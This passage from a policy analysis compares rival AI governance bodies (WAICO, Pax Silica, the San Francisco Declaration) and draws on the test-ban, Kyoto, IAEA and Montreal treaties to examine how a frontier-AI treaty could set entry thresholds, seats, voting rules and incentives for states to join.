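The rival UN convention also did less damage than its opponents had feared. The Budapest Convention had 64 parties at the end of 2019, when the UN vote took place, and gained about 16 more over the next six years. Western governments lost that vote but took part in the drafting, and the new convention covers many of the same offences as Budapest. When Iran tried to delete a human-rights clause in August 2024, it lost by 102 votes to 23. Human-rights groups still think the UN convention gives repressive governments too much help in obtaining evidence about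 their critics. Both predictions about outsiders came true, since they joined the first convention and also supported a second.

### Shanghai, then Washington

On 26 July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, Li warned delegates of an emerging AI "monopoly" and offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. Tanner and colleagues note that President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions.

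The United States launched Pax Silica five months after Li's speech. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology-policy institute, lists seven countries that signed the group's declaration in December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ten more partners joined around its second summit, on 25 and 26 June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and the rest were Kazakhstan, the EU and three EU members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands). This brought the total to 24 signatories, and by August there were 25.

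At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, which a government can sign without joining Pax Silica. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to favour "pro-growth policies over strict regulations".

On 16 July, three weeks after the American summit, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement. Caixin Global (2026) lists Brazil, Russia, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Venezuela among them, and stresses that the organisation is outside the UN system. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) describes all 29 as Global South countries, but *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, counts six from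 its region, including Russia and Belarus.

WAICO had 38 signatories by November. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily (2026), less than four months after the ceremony. None of the other 37 had ratified by then.

### What members get and what they owe

| | Pax Silica declaration | AI opportunity statement | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 25 (August 2026) | 35 (June 2026) | 38 (November 2026) |
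| On offer | Joint investment, some American funding, faster shipping of chips and minerals | Public association with the United States | Training, common technical standards, support for open-source AI |
| Expected of members | Cooperation on supply chains and export controls | Light regulation of AI | Legal duties for states that ratify, once the agreement is in force |
| Legal force | Non-binding | Non-binding | Treaty |

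Pax Silica members can take part in shared AI investment projects. The European Commission expects membership to create opportunities for European businesses and improve coordination among allies. Public funding is modest so far. In July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, or $150 million at most. Tanner and colleagues say the money is for a system that certifies where chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs. Panama's ports will try it first, and other members will get it if the trial succeeds.

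The group's main attraction is probably access to American chips and capital, which the declaration doesn't guarantee. The United States can't force members to keep the commitments they signed, and can only offer less to those that disappoint it.

RCC lists WAICO's stated functions as aligning technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source software. If WAICO's standards became common in Africa and Asia, Chinese companies would find it easier to sell there, and a member such as Ethiopia could influence what the standards require. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the agreement's aims in broad terms, saying AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". None of these functions or aims would stop a Chinese or Russian company from training or publishing a dangerous model.

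The most concrete benefit announced at the July conference was 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University. Split equally among WAICO's other 37 signatories, the places would come to about 135 each. But China offered them to developing countries in general, and if non-members can have them too, they are no reason to join. Chinese open-weight models are no reason to join either, because non-members can also use them.

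Members' costs are less clear. Guey and colleagues, writing a month before the signing, noted that nobody had yet defined who would pay for WAICO or who would make its decisions. A government that signs before it knows its dues either is confident that they will be small or expects China to cover most of them. China might well do so, since it gains the most from WAICO, but members would then be less able to disagree with China.

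For now, joining either camp commits a government to very little, so how quickly both have grown is weak evidence for any theory about what excluded states will do. Pax Silica's membership more than tripled in eight months, as supporters of small groups predict, but members did not have to make the kind of sacrifice that a limit on frontier training would require.

### The letter and Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan signed up to both Pax Silica and WAICO. It joined Pax Silica in June, the first Central Asian country to do so, and American officials publicised the move because Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips. In July a Kazakh deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement. In Shanghai, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership in founding WAICO and said it could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind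 creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners to choose (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*). The letter was meant for the 35 signatories of the opportunity statement, one of which is the United States itself. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", and that signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment and not just a "membership subscription". It did not name China. Reuters also reported that Kazakhstan's double membership had alarmed Washington, and it knew of no other country that had joined both.

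No public source confirms that Washington sent the letter. The draft was undated, the State Department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents", and Diarra (2026), in *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition*, described it as still unsent on 17 August. The draft is therefore evidence of what some American officials wanted, not of a rule that any government has had to follow.

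If the United States did impose such a rule, membership of Pax Silica would mean more, because a government that gave up WAICO to stay in would have shown that it valued the American offer. But the rule would also make it easy for China to argue that the United States is dividing the world into blocs. Choosing between the two bodies would be unusually hard for Kazakhstan, which borders both China and Russia and sells minerals to any willing buyer.

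A similar American effort failed a decade earlier. When China was founding the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the Obama administration urged its allies to stay out. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join. France, Germany and Italy followed within days, and South Korea and Australia soon after. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, but without the United States or Japan. The bank had loans and contracts to offer, which WAICO so far doesn't, so a government might be more willing to stay out of WAICO.

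### Nine governments or ten

In November the United States tried a different approach and asked willing partners to commit further. On the 15th, at a Pax Silica retreat in San Francisco, ten governments signed the *San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity*. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

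Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on its first day. The Financial Times, which broke the story, counted nine, and EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) repeated that count. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the Financial Times report, lists the nine and omits Singapore. The State Department's announcement, relayed in The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), includes Singapore, as does *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days, so a later count could be higher.

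The signatories promised to do more to protect sensitive AI technology that would give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage. They defined this technology broadly. 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that "sensitive technology" covers software, materials and know-how, and the parts and raw materials needed to make them. "Critical infrastructure" ranges from ports and power systems to digital platforms. The governments also agreed to cooperate against economic coercion and to reduce their dependence on any single supplier.

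They will do this through five working groups, on policies that encourage innovation, AI use in important industries, supply-chain cooperation, supply-chain security centres, and protecting technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Whether restrictions follow will depend on the working groups and on how far Korea or the Emirates will go against a country they trade with heavily.

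Kazakhstan didn't sign, but neither did Chile, Greece and Panama, which had joined Pax Silica at the same time, so its absence doesn't show that Washington had punished it. The group seems to be dividing into a small core that takes on more commitments and a wider circle that doesn't. A body can grow this way without weakening its rules, and the arrangement avoids the ultimatum in the August draft.

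China objected the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said AI was the common wealth of humanity and that governments shouldn't draw ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive small circles". *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive members' companies of a large market.

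The point about costs is fair, and many Western companies would agree with it. The complaint about ideology is weaker, because Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies and India has close ties with Russia. The main thing the ten have in common is a wish to depend less on China. They have some reason for this, since China, as Stanciuc notes, used its near-monopolies in critical minerals to retaliate during its tariff war with the United States. The newspaper did not mention that retaliation when it accused Washington of "blockading" the supply chain.

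### Whether China would have founded WAICO anyway

China proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica existed, so the proposal can't have been a response to it. The American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are a more plausible cause, since they began in October 2022, nearly three years before Li's warning about a monopoly.

Beijing could also point to the Western-led bodies that didn't include it. Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as "competitive regime creation", a political science term for dissatisfied states setting up new institutions to contest the rules of existing ones. Xi said China was answering the call of the Global South. On this account, an invitation to the existing bodies might have made WAICO unnecessary.

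Other evidence suggests that China wanted an organisation of its own. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, the declaration that preceded WAICO, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, to which Britain had already invited China. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Shanghai conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of that initiative. China also had a full seat in the UN's Global Dialogue but still went ahead with WAICO. A seat in someone else's organisation wouldn't have let China write the charter, host the headquarters and choose the first projects.

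China might have acted differently if Western governments had treated it differently. A partial invitation to one summit is not much inclusion, and the UN forum can't negotiate. But Russia's behaviour over cybercrime suggests that a great power that dislikes the rules will build an alternative as readily when it is included as when it is left out. China would probably have founded something like WAICO anyway, perhaps later or with a narrower purpose.

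The other 37 signatories may have had different reasons, but exclusion explains only part of their behaviour too. More than 80 of the 118 states that the UN's Advisory Body had counted as left out did not sign up to WAICO, and some of the states that did sign had already been included elsewhere. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had all been at Bletchley, and Kazakhstan had joined the American group only weeks before.

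So being left out was neither necessary nor sufficient for joining WAICO, but it did make recruitment easier. Most of the signatories had no seat in the Western-led bodies, so they had nothing to lose by signing, and China could offer them founder status, which no one else had done. Adan's warning about a gap for rivals to fill is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why others accepted China's invitation than of why China issued it.

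It is also too early to treat WAICO as a rival in every respect. Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", which suggests he did not see it as a threat to the UN's own forum. WAICO could become a training agency that leaves rules on frontier AI to others. In November the Chinese foreign ministry said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai (2026). If it kept to that, a state could belong to both WAICO and a Western-led safety agreement without much difficulty.

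### What later accessions would show

The states that have signed since July seem to have done so for different reasons. Iran and Sudan, which signed on 31 July, have few alternatives, because Western governments keep both at a distance. Vietnam signed the same day but has many, since it trades heavily with both the United States and China. Its policy of staying on good terms with everyone explains its choice better than resentment at being left out does.

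Ratifications would be better evidence than signatures. Signing is easy, but ratifying usually requires a vote in parliament and, eventually, a contribution to the budget. If most signatories had still not ratified after two or three years, signing up to WAICO would look like a diplomatic courtesy to Beijing. If they ratified soon after China announced loans or data centres for them, those benefits would be the more likely motive, and a Western body that offered only a seat couldn't compete.

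A Western-led body could test the argument about exclusion directly by admitting some of WAICO's members. GPAI, for example, could admit Indonesia. If Indonesia then let its WAICO membership lapse, exclusion was probably its reason for joining. If it kept both memberships, as Brazil has, it wanted something from each body. The test works only if the United States doesn't force countries to choose between the two, because a country that left WAICO for fear of what it would lose by staying wouldn't have shown why it joined.

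If rich democracies joined WAICO, that would also settle part of the question. South Korea, for example, already has a seat in several Western-led bodies, and it joined the Chinese-led infrastructure bank despite American objections. If it also signed the WAICO agreement, exclusion could not be the reason.

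## Negotiating the terms of membership

A treaty can be open to every state and still depend on a few of them. Negotiators usually arrange this through the entry-into-force threshold, the number or kind of ratifications a treaty needs before it binds anyone. A low threshold lets willing states start early, but they may be bound while their rivals are not. A high threshold protects them from that, but it can let a single government delay the treaty for everyone else.

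### The test ban's 44 states

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has still not taken effect. Any state may join, but the treaty binds nobody until 44 named states have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, these were the members of the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that had nuclear power or research reactors. The list therefore includes Bangladesh and Peru as well as the United States and China.

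The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that the treaty had 179 parties by the end of August 2026, but nine of the 44 were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023. Brazil and the Republic of Korea are also among the 44 and have ratified, but the treaty can't enter into force without the missing nine.

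India objected to the 44-state rule from the start. *History of the Treaty*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), records that India called the rule unprecedented and contrary to customary international law. India also complained that the nuclear powers had not promised to disarm by a fixed date. The rule let India block a treaty it disliked, but it also meant that other governments would blame India for doing so. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) lists the rule among the disputed points of the final draft, because it could endanger the treaty.

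The treaty has had some effect without being in force. In November 1996 the signatories set up a preparatory commission, which has built a global network for detecting tests. Countries have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945, though the end of the Cold War probably explains much of that fall. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. An AI treaty would suffer more from a lack of inspections, because seismographs can detect an underground explosion from abroad, while nobody can reliably tell from outside what a data centre is computing.

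Latin American governments agreed in 1967 to ban nuclear weapons from their region through the Treaty of Tlatelolco. The treaty also set very demanding conditions for taking effect, but each state could waive them and be bound at once. Enough did so for the treaty to take effect in 1969. Brazil ratified without waiving the conditions and was not bound until 1994. Willing states could begin an AI treaty in the same way, although they would give up their protection against a rival that held back.

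### Russia's price for Kyoto

A treaty's threshold for taking effect can also depend on how much of the problem its members account for. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, needed 55 ratifications, including enough developed countries to cover 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent and Russia for 17 per cent. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia, because the other developed countries accounted for only 47 per cent. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* called Russia's ratification "vital".

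Australia, Canada and Japan had another 14 per cent between them. Together they could block the protocol, though none of them could alone. EcoEquity, a group that campaigns for fairness in climate policy, complained in *After Marrakech* (2002) that these countries and Russia knew they had a veto and used the November 2001 talks in Marrakesh to weaken the rules.

Russia gained from the Marrakesh talks. That July, negotiators in Bonn had let it count up to 17 million tonnes of carbon a year absorbed by its forests, according to the environmental news service edie. In Marrakesh they raised the limit to 33 million. The new limit applied to each of five years, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, so the change was worth up to 80 million tonnes in all. Russia's emissions were already about 30 per cent below their 1990 level, and Kyoto required only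 that they not exceed the 1990 level. Russia could therefore ratify without cutting emissions and sell its spare allowances to countries such as Japan.

Russia still waited three more years. In April 2004 the Carnegie Endowment published an argument that President Vladimir Putin should ratify the Kyoto Protocol in exchange for the EU's consent to Russia joining the WTO. The EU consented a month later. Putin said the EU had "met us halfway" and promised to move faster on Kyoto, as DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* (2004) reported. Russia delivered its ratification in November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Russia also stood to earn a lot from selling allowances, so it might eventually have ratified without the trade deal.

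The threshold prevented the protocol from taking effect with only a few small emitters. But it rewarded Russia for its 1990 emissions, regardless of what Russia planned to do about emissions afterwards.

### The same rule with computing power

A treaty on frontier AI could base its threshold on shares of the world's computing power. In the UN Scientific Panel's 2025 figures for the largest AI supercomputers, 75 per cent is in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent everywhere else. A state could block the treaty by itself if the other states' combined share was below the threshold.

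| Threshold | If the United States stays out (25% left) | If China stays out (85% left) | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Cannot be met | Cannot be met | United States or China |
| 80% | Cannot be met | Can be met | United States |
| 20% | Can be met | Can be met | Neither |

With a threshold of 90 per cent, the United States and China would each have a veto and no other state would, because the two together make up exactly 90 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the United States could bring the treaty into force without China if countries with half of the remaining 10 per cent also joined. Few American presidents would want to do this, since it would restrain American companies but not Chinese ones. China would therefore have much more influence than its share alone would give it.

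A threshold of 20 per cent gives neither the United States nor China a veto, but the United States could meet it alone, so negotiators would also need to require a minimum number of states, as they did for the Kyoto Protocol. If the United States refused to join, China would gain the power to block the treaty, because all the other countries together have only 10 per cent. Russia gained the same power over Kyoto in 2001. A coalition of middle powers could bring the treaty into force without the United States or China only if the threshold was 10 per cent or less, or if entry into force depended only on the number of ratifications.

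Governments would also dispute the figures. On Epoch AI's more recent estimate, all other countries together could only just reach 90 per cent without China, so whether China had a veto would depend on how many smuggled chips the negotiators counted. They would also have to decide whether an American company's chips in Abu Dhabi were American or Emirati. A table of computing power would be out of date within a year or two, whereas Kyoto's negotiators could work from fixed 1990 emissions.

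Naming the United States and China would be simpler, but each could then wait for the other to ratify first. They might therefore have to ratify on the same day, or agree that their duties would start at the same time.

### Reserved seats

Members of a universal body don't need equal power. Under the IAEA's statute, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) reprints, the agency is based on the "sovereign equality of all its members", and applicants must show that they are able and willing to carry out their obligations. Every member belongs to the General Conference, but a 35-seat Board of Governors makes many of the important decisions, including whether a state has broken its inspection agreement.

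Each year the outgoing Board of the IAEA designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. This usually fills 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. The eleven winners announced in IAEA (2025) included Niger, Peru and Togo. Brazil, China and India were also on the resulting Board. India therefore helps supervise nuclear inspections even though it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

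If governments filled an AI council purely by computing power, Africa and Latin America would probably get no seats. An IAEA-style regional rule would guarantee a seat to the leading state in each region, which in Latin America might well be Brazil. The United States and China would also be sure of seats, so they would have less need to insist on a veto.

Governments have argued about seats on the IAEA's Board since before the agency opened. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, traces disputes over how many seats each region gets, which seats the Board fills itself and what qualifies a state for one. It also counts 12 member states that belong to no regional group and so can't sit on the Board. In 1999 members approved expanding the Board to 43 seats, but the change had still not taken effect 25 years later.

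Reserved seats are also hard to take away. In June 2026 the EU told the Board it was unacceptable that Russia, a designated member, continued to violate the sovereignty of another member state. But the EU acknowledged that the Board had made its designations under the statute, according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026). If an AI body reserved seats by computing power, its founders would need to agree in advance when a state could lose its seat.

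### Observers and votes

Members give up less when they admit a state as an observer, since an observer has no vote and takes on few duties. China could join the network of testing institutes as an observer, which would let members keep their most sensitive tests to themselves. But an observer's place may depend on an invitation. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, then stopped receiving invitations after its relations with Beijing worsened.

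Voting rules determine how far a full member can obstruct the rest. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so India could stop it from adopting the nuclear test-ban treaty. Australia then submitted an identical draft to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority and adopted it in September 1996. The Assembly could adopt the treaty over India's objection, but it could not make India ratify it.

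Majority voting is more useful for changing rules that states have already accepted. Since 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals have been able to tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote, provided that it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The decision binds even parties that voted against it. An AI body could lower a computing limit in the same way, and neither rich nor poor countries could impose the change on the other group. But an outvoted government might leave, and an agreement on frontier training would be unlikely to survive if the United States left.

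*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and left open whether decisions should be made by consensus or simple majority. Under the draft superintelligence treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, the council would try for 24 hours to reach consensus on changes to technical rules, then decide by majority vote. In an emergency, the head of the secretariat could change a computing limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Any party could block an amendment to the main text by objecting.

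### One convention, several protocols

Negotiators can also divide a treaty so that nearly every state joins the general part and fewer take on the demanding parts. The general part is a framework convention, which sets out shared aims and a procedure for agreeing on separate protocols later. The UN's 1992 climate convention is an example, and the Kyoto Protocol was negotiated under it.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) proposed a detailed version for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute. States would first agree on a broad aim, such as ensuring "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI, and set up a Conference of the Parties to guide later talks. To save time, they might leave all other new institutions to the protocols.

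The paper outlines nine possible protocols. Three deal with benefits, including access to AI tools and a fair distribution of the economic gains. Four deal with the risks of concentrated power, manipulation, military use and harm to public safety. The last two cover how humanity should make decisions about future AI, including systems that might be sentient.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose negotiating the public-safety protocol first, because the harm it addresses could be catastrophic and might be possible within a few years. A core group of states could adopt it, but it should eventually apply to every country. It would sort AI systems into four tiers.

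| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | No common restrictions |
| 2 | Manageable | Developers and users need licences that meet common standards |
| 3 | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may build and run the system |
| 4 | Unacceptable | Nobody may build the system until safety methods improve |

Five institutions would run the scheme, and governments could adapt existing bodies for some of them. A council would set the tiers and decide on penalties, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write the licensing standards and check that states followed them. The joint laboratory would do work too risky for companies, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

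Suppose a company wanted to train a model that might help someone design a pathogen. The commission would assess the risk. If the model belonged in tier two, a national regulator could license it after outside tests and security checks. If it belonged in tier three, the company would have to leave the work to the joint laboratory.

The plan's main strength is that most states could join something immediately while a smaller group worked on safety. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues don't say which states belong in the core group, how many must ratify or when the protocol should widen. This is a serious gap because of the joint laboratory. If the group left out China, members would forbid their own companies to build tier-three systems while Chinese companies continued. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that if AI advances quickly and nobody can control it reliably, the licensing system would have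 to keep computing power from anyone outside it. Only a group that firmly controlled the chip supply could do that.

The core group is also hard to reconcile with the paper's principle that a "globally representative process" should decide on risks to all humanity. If twenty states chose the first limits, the rest would join a system they had not designed. Giving later members a vote on new limits would help, though the first limits would probably shape the later ones.

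Dividing a treaty into protocols may also let states accept the benefits and refuse the duties. India, for example, could sign a protocol on sharing AI tools but not the one on safety. Members could require states to sign both, but they would then lose much of the flexibility they wanted. A government can also influence a protocol it has no intention of joining. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that the United States argued over the Kyoto Protocol's reporting rules in Marrakesh, months after rejecting the protocol. It could do so because it was a party to the parent convention.

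The two-step method isn't always quick either. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years after the 1985 framework convention on the ozone layer, but the Kyoto Protocol didn't take effect until 2005, 13 years after the climate convention. A framework convention on AI could also be too broad. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Maas and Villalobos advise guarding against this by listing the protocols at the start, with a timetable for each. The CIGI paper lists the protocols but gives no timetable.

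### Paying states to join

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, and the substitutes for CFCs cost more. In 1990 the richer members created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. It began at $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

An AI fund could pay for regulators, testing institutes and computing time. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues suggest in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that members could also get access to advanced AI itself. A partnership of governments and companies, which they call a Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or develop the systems and supply them to states that accepted the rules. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument that this might also appeal to leading AI states, because it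 could increase their share of the world market.

Ho and colleagues caution that this may not work well. Many countries lack the infrastructure and skills to make much use of advanced AI, so access might be worth less to them than it seems. Generous sharing could also spread the abilities the agreement was supposed to contain.

The Montreal Protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but only if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year. An AI treaty could similarly give a country more time to set up its regulator, as long as its data centres stayed below a certain size. Without such a condition, a developer could move a restricted training run to a country that was still exempt.

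### Closing the market to non-members

Besides offering money, the Montreal Protocol's members penalized states that stayed out. From 1990 they banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and they later banned exports to them. The protocol also provided for limits on trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans if the members agreed that it was meeting the same limits as they were. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, probably in part because of the trade rules. Taiwan could not join but followed the limits.

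This kind of penalty costs non-members more as membership grows. Suppose that following AI safety rules would cost a country $30 million a year, and that losing all its foreign trade in AI products would cost it $100 million. If its loss is proportional to the members' share of that trade, it does better to join once they account for more than 30 per cent. An agreement that included the United States might pass that threshold from the start, though not for countries that mostly download free models and would lose little.

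Ho and colleagues compare import limits on AI to aviation, where states can keep out flights from countries that don't meet international safety standards. The aviation rule is fairly easy to enforce because aircraft have to land somewhere, but an AI model can reach users over the internet from almost anywhere, so governments would have to rely on cloud companies, app stores and payment firms to block it.

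Scholefield and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which an international organisation certifies whole countries and each certified country must restrict its AI trade with uncertified ones. They also cite research showing that treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included means of enforcement. That is encouraging for trade limits, but governments may be readier to accept enforcement in treaties they already expect to comply with.

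The draft superintelligence treaty would deny non-members far more. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment to make those chips. They would also need permission to sell non-members other advanced chips, including the 28-nanometre chips found in many cars and household devices. A non-member could therefore lose supplies for industries that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

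A country that stayed out would still face enforcement. If there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres, but only as a last resort. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It would then face the same threat of attack.

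The draft's commentary compares a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a full-scale nuclear war. If that comparison is right, milder penalties would be inadequate. But a government that doubts the comparison will see the treaty mainly as a threat, and members would hardly dare to carry out that threat against a nuclear power such as Russia or India. Members can promise not to treat attacks made to enforce the treaty as aggression against one another, but the treaty can't remove the legal rights of a state that never signed it.

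### Sanctions, Taiwan and export controls

Sanctions would make it difficult to offer Russia the same rewards as other members. Promising Russia shared computing power would require an exemption from the limits on chip sales, and Ukraine's supporters would resist the exemption. Russia might accept other benefits, such as warnings about dangerous cyberattacks, but the warnings could reveal weaknesses that Russian hackers might use.

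Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, and China would object if it signed a treaty as one, but Taiwan could take part in other ways. It joined the WTO in January 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites although Taiwan isn't a member, and an AI agency could inspect its chip factories under a similar arrangement. While the WTO was considering both applications, China had strong reasons to be accommodating because it wanted to join too. China may have fewer such reasons now, and Taiwan might not trust inspectors who answered to a council on which China had a seat.

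Export controls complicate negotiations between the United States and China, the two states an agreement most needs. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, as long as the new agency tracked the sales. China would gain legal access to chips that the United States now withholds, although sales of chipmaking equipment would still need closer review. This access could give Beijing a strong reason to join. It would also make the treaty harder to pass in the US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority and rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

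### Small delegations and slow treaties

At the 2001 climate talks in Marrakesh, delegates negotiated in parallel groups on reporting, emissions trading and compliance, and some of these split into smaller drafting groups. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the G77 and China said they had not had time to consider one compromise text in detail. Ministers settled the final package early on a Saturday morning. A country with two delegates could have followed only a fraction of these negotiations. The talks also produced a plan to train negotiators from the least developed countries in language and bargaining.

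A convention with nine protocols would put similar demands on small delegations, and AI experts are scarce and expensive. The agency that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose would handle licensing and auditing for countries without a suitable body of their own. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal for regional testing institutes. Both ideas would help a small state carry out an agreement, but it would still need its own advisers during the negotiations.

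Each additional party also makes negotiations longer. Before Russia could join the WTO, each member could demand a separate deal with it. In May 2004, after years of talks, Russia had still not settled with China, Japan or the United States, and it became a member in 2012. If every pair of states had to reach its own agreement, twenty states would need 190 agreements and all 193 UN members would need 18,528. Blocs such as the G77 greatly reduce that number, although their members first have to agree among themselves.

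Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, it would have fallen roughly twentyfold during the test-ban negotiations, which lasted from January 1994 to September 1996, and more than three-thousandfold in the seven years between Kyoto's adoption and its entry into force. If governments fixed a computing limit in a treaty and took that long to ratify it, developers could use a tiny fraction of the permitted computation to build models as dangerous as those the limit was meant to prevent.

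Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers therefore want to revise such limits as often as every couple of months. A conference of 193 governments could not do that, so the members would have to let a small council or technical staff set the limits. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of frontier or like-minded states may need to handle urgent risks first, with broader membership where long-term consensus matters. They warn that such a group may find it "harder to enlist other countries later". Its founders could make recruitment easier by publishing the entry conditions at the start and promising new members a vote on the next revision of the limits.
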